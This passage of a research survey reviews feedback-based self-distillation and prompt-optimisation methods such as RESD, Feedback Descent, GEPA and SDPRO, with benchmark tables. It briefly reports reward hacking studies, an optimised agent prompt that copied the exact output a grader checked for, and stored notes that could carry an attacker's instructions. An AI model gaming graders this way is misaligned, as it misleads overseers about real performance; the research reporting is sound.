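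| Help in the self-teacher's prompt | Overall change in probabilities at the error | Change in the probability of the student's own tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference solution | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| Critique by the same model | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.99 | −0.90 |

Both critics wrote their critiques using the same reference solution as the self-teacher in the first row. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires reasoning, which a model can do by writing a critique but not by merely scoring tokens. RESD's gains from written diagnoses support this.

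GPT-5.2's critiques also made the self-teacher more likely to express doubt, which full solutions suppress. On the logic puzzles, a word such as "wait" or "actually" was the self-teacher's first choice for the next word at 23.9% of positions after an error when it had the critique, compared with 4.9% when it had the solution.

However, these are measurements of the training signal, not of what a student learns from it. The strongest signal also required a much better critic. GPT-5.2 located an error to within five sentences in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%. When a model has to critique itself, feedback may have only a small advantage over a solution. But *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that one or two bullet points of the student's own feedback, at the best settings, matched the largest gain from supervised fine-tuning without the model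 losing earlier skills.

More feedback can make a model perform worse. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) used SDPO to train agents using what they observed in their environment. Giving the self-teacher fuller feedback lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.4% to 22.5%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 36.8% to 30.6%.

The case for error messages and critiques therefore rests on only a few experiments. Raw error messages added 12 points on problems the model had trained on, but in RESD's comparisons they helped little on new ones. Written diagnoses of those errors produced large gains on new problems. This is the best evidence that feedback itself can produce the gains from self-distillation, but it comes from one research group and a handful of tasks.

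## Can feedback be used without changing the model's weights?

A developer can use feedback without changing the model's weights by putting all the lessons from the feedback into a text, such as a prompt, a program or a set of notes. A language model reads the feedback and revises the text. RESD also keeps a list of lessons as text, but it trains the weights as well.

In Reflexion (2023), an agent writes comments on its own failures and rereads them before its next attempt. Tayal and colleagues report that it solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems this way. TextGrad (2024) treats critiques like gradients and passes them backwards through a chain of model calls, so that each text in the chain gets its own suggested change.

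### Feedback Descent

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a loop for improving any text that is easier to judge than to write, such as the code for a drawing of a unicorn.

1. A language model writes a first version from the task description alone.
2. The model reads the best version so far and all the feedback collected, then proposes a new version.
3. An evaluator compares the new version with the best one, picks a winner and gives its reasons, for example that the legs should connect to the body.
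4. The software stores the reasons, whichever version won.
5. If the new version won, it becomes the best version. The loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out or several rounds bring no improvement.

TextGrad bases each revision only on the latest version, whereas Feedback Descent also uses what it learned from versions that lost.

The most demanding experiment was a search for molecules that bind to one of six proteins. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, so a language model can edit it. The score was

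−Vina − 10 × (1 − QED)

where Vina is a simulated binding energy (more negative is better) and QED rates how drug-like a molecule is, from 0 to 1. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a post about the method, compares two molecules. One has a Vina of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, so it scores 6.8 − 1.76 = 5.04. The other has −7.1 and 0.714, and scores 4.24. From the scores, a program can learn only that the first is better. The full feedback adds that the first lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second one bind. An obvious next step is to add that group to the first molecule.

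Lee and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of the loop, starting from three simple molecules such as benzene.

| Method | Average score over six proteins |
| --- | --- |
| TextGrad | 7.89 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecules | 8.90 |
| Best specialised method (GP-BO) | 9.46 |
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Feedback Descent, told only which molecule won | 8.17 |
| Feedback Descent, with reasons shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
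| Independent samples with no feedback | 8.13 |

For three of the six proteins, Feedback Descent found a molecule that beat the best of about 260,000 in a reference database. According to Stanford AI Lab, it also needed 3.8 times fewer docking simulations than REINVENT on average.

The last three rows are the best evidence that the content of the feedback matters. Adding reasons to a bare verdict raised the score by 1.74 points, and shuffled reasons were worse than none. The comparison with REINVENT is weaker evidence because Feedback Descent had a language model's knowledge of chemistry, a description of each protein and comparisons with known compounds, while REINVENT learned from scores. All the scores come from simulation, so laboratory tests might rank the molecules differently.

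In the drawing experiment, Lee and colleagues compared five rounds of Feedback Descent with a single request that included the judge's full criteria. Feedback Descent won every comparison in 13 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and at least half in each of the others. GPT-5-mini both gave the feedback and picked the winners, so the result mainly shows that the method can produce drawings that GPT-5-mini prefers.

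### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the prompt-rewriting method that Biddulph and Carroll later used to study reward hacking. It can handle systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. One round works as follows:

1. GEPA picks a candidate, which is a full set of prompts, from a pool.
2. The system attempts a few training problems with those prompts. GEPA records the reasoning, the tool calls and any text from the grader, such as compiler errors.
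3. A language model reads this record, works out what caused the successes and failures, and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The system attempts the same problems again. If the score rises, the new candidate joins the pool and GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The search tends to get stuck if step 1 always picks the current best candidate. GEPA instead picks from the candidates that have the top score on at least one validation problem. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B solves only problem 4. B has a much lower average, but it may contain a lesson that A lacks. GEPA keeps both and picks A three times as often as B. Across four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best candidate.

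One prompt that GEPA improved was for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, and that the second should look for what is missing. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

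Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, giving GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. Lee and colleagues later ran Feedback Descent on four of the same tasks.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent | GEPA's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 3,593 |
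| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | – | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | – | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average and lost only on AIME. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues say it used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts but kept searching. Over the whole search, it used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. Most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, and on every task it reached its best result within 737 training rollouts.

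GRPO received only scores, while GEPA also received text from the grader. The experiment therefore changes both the information available and where the lessons are stored. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about such comparisons in general. GRPO also had few rollouts by the standards of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had over 200 times as many, though for a much broader task. The results show that GEPA learns faster at first, but they don't show how well GRPO would perform with more rollouts.

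A prompt can also improve a model whose weights are unavailable. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3-8B raised the average to 62.0, so most of what they contained was useful to a different model.

### Later tests of GEPA

In October 2026, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA, it lowered DeepSeek's score by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points and found no prompt better than the original for Qwen.

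The HotpotQA result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant passages, mixed with irrelevant ones, so there was no search to improve. Scores were already above 81% with a one-line prompt. In mathematics, they attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to presenting answers in the form the grader expected. GEPA's prompt included instructions to write only the boxed answer and to give exact values instead of decimals.

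They also show how easily a prompt search can fool itself. Suppose GEPA tests k prompts on n validation problems and keeps the best. Even if none of them is truly better than the original, the winner will appear better by roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single problem. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's apparent gain was only 1.3 points, and it vanished on the test set. In mathematics, the same formula gives 3.4 points. The apparent gain there was 6.0, and it carried over.

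Other comparisons are mixed. In *PrefPO* (2026), a search based on pairwise preferences averaged 87.5% on nine reasoning tasks, against 87.0% for GEPA. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA hardly improved on the base model on varied reasoning problems, and describes GEPA's prompts as memorising the training examples. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found clear signs of memorisation in an agent that works in a computer terminal. GEPA expanded the agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195, with lessons for individual named tasks. One lesson included the exact output text that a task's grader checked for.

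### Why text can change after a few trials

A prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly because the model can already follow instructions. A one-sentence instruction to look for missing information affects every later search. Training the same habit into the weights with rewards takes many small steps, because an update from a handful of rollouts is mostly noise, and a large step would amplify that noise.

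A revised text is easy to test before anyone relies on it. GEPA tries each new prompt on a few problems and discards it if the score doesn't rise. Ordinary weight training applies each update without such a check.

Lee and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for using reasons as well as verdicts. In their idealised problem, a text has d independent qualities to adjust, and a program samples N versions at random and keeps the best. Once N is large, the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), so halving it takes 2^(d/2) times as many samples, or 32 times as many for 10 qualities and 1,024 times as many for 20. If feedback instead points in the right direction on every quality at once, the number of steps doesn't depend on d. If each comment covers only one quality, the number of comments grows in proportion to d, which is still far better than random sampling.

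The argument explains why a critique works better than blind trial and error, but it does little to show that a critique works better than GRPO, which also estimates a direction, by averaging many grades. Critiques can also be used to update a model's weights, not just its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues did this with error messages while searching for a solution to a single hard problem.

### What a prompt costs

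A developer who uses feedback to produce a molecule, a drawing or a program needs only the finished text, but a prompt meant to improve a model has to accompany every request. In tests by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA's mathematics prompt shortened Qwen's reasoning, but the prompt was so long that Qwen's total token use still rose by 63%. A prompt can also hold only so many lessons before they become hard to follow.

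Most lessons apply only to the task they came from. Advice on a second document search doesn't help with a geometry problem, so a developer who wants to improve many skills needs many prompts and a way to choose between them. Tayal and colleagues warn that stored notes can preserve mistakes, go out of date or carry an attacker's instructions from one session to the next.

A prompt also can't easily give a model an ability it lacks. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues write in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from training the weights. This qualification of the earlier results is notable because the team includes GEPA's lead author.

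### Why Feedback Descent failed on the puzzles

In experiments by Song and colleagues, Feedback Descent changed the puzzle scores by less than half a point, while their own methods, which train the model's weights, reached 80% or more.

This is a fair test of whether a better prompt can replace training on these puzzles, but it doesn't use the method's main strength. In the molecule experiment, Feedback Descent kept improving one object, and all the feedback applied to that object. Here, a critique of one grid may be that a particular cell is open, which is useless for the next grid. Only general advice can go into a shared prompt, and a small model may not reliably follow a long procedure even when the prompt describes it correctly.

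Feedback Descent did much better on stories, where general advice about style applies to every task, and beat GRPO. But it scored below the untrained model on the broader WritingBench, perhaps because the optimised prompt had become specialised in stories.

### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Developers can combine prompt optimisation with weight training. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) describes optimising the prompts first, then training the weights with those prompts fixed. Tiwari and colleagues alternate between the two. In each cycle, GEPA finds several good prompts for the current model, then reinforcement learning trains the model for six steps using all of them.

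This combined method matched the best accuracy from reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps on two tasks, and in about 70% as many in mathematics. These counts exclude the rollouts needed for the prompt searches. The model also changed less than with reinforcement learning alone and stayed better at learning new tasks. In one run, the training task switched from checking claims to predicting the output of code. Over the next 200 steps, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on the new task from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

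*On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* describes SDPRO, a 2026 method that aims to make the optimized prompt unnecessary. GEPA first uses feedback to find a better prompt, then on-policy self-distillation trains the model to behave as it would with that prompt. Another search can then start from the improved model.

After three cycles on HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 points higher than with GEPA alone and 22.5 points higher than with GRPO, using the same compute. GEPA alone was therefore 17.8 points ahead of GRPO, so most of the advantage over GRPO came from the prompt search. Scores on HoVer and IFBench, which were not used in training, did not fall, and some rose. The researchers call the results a proof of concept, and the main comparison covers one model and one task.

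Kim and colleagues found a loss of doubt when the self-teacher can see a worked solution. SDPRO may avoid this because its self-teacher sees a general prompt that doesn't contain the answer to each problem, so it still has to work out the answer.

The most effective prompt isn't necessarily the best one to distil. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts for problems that a model usually fails, then trains their effect into the weights. Prompts written by a stronger model produced more correct answers than the model's own prompts. But they led to reasoning that the model could not yet produce unaided, and it kept only a fraction of the gain once the prompt was removed. It kept a larger share of the gain from its own prompts.
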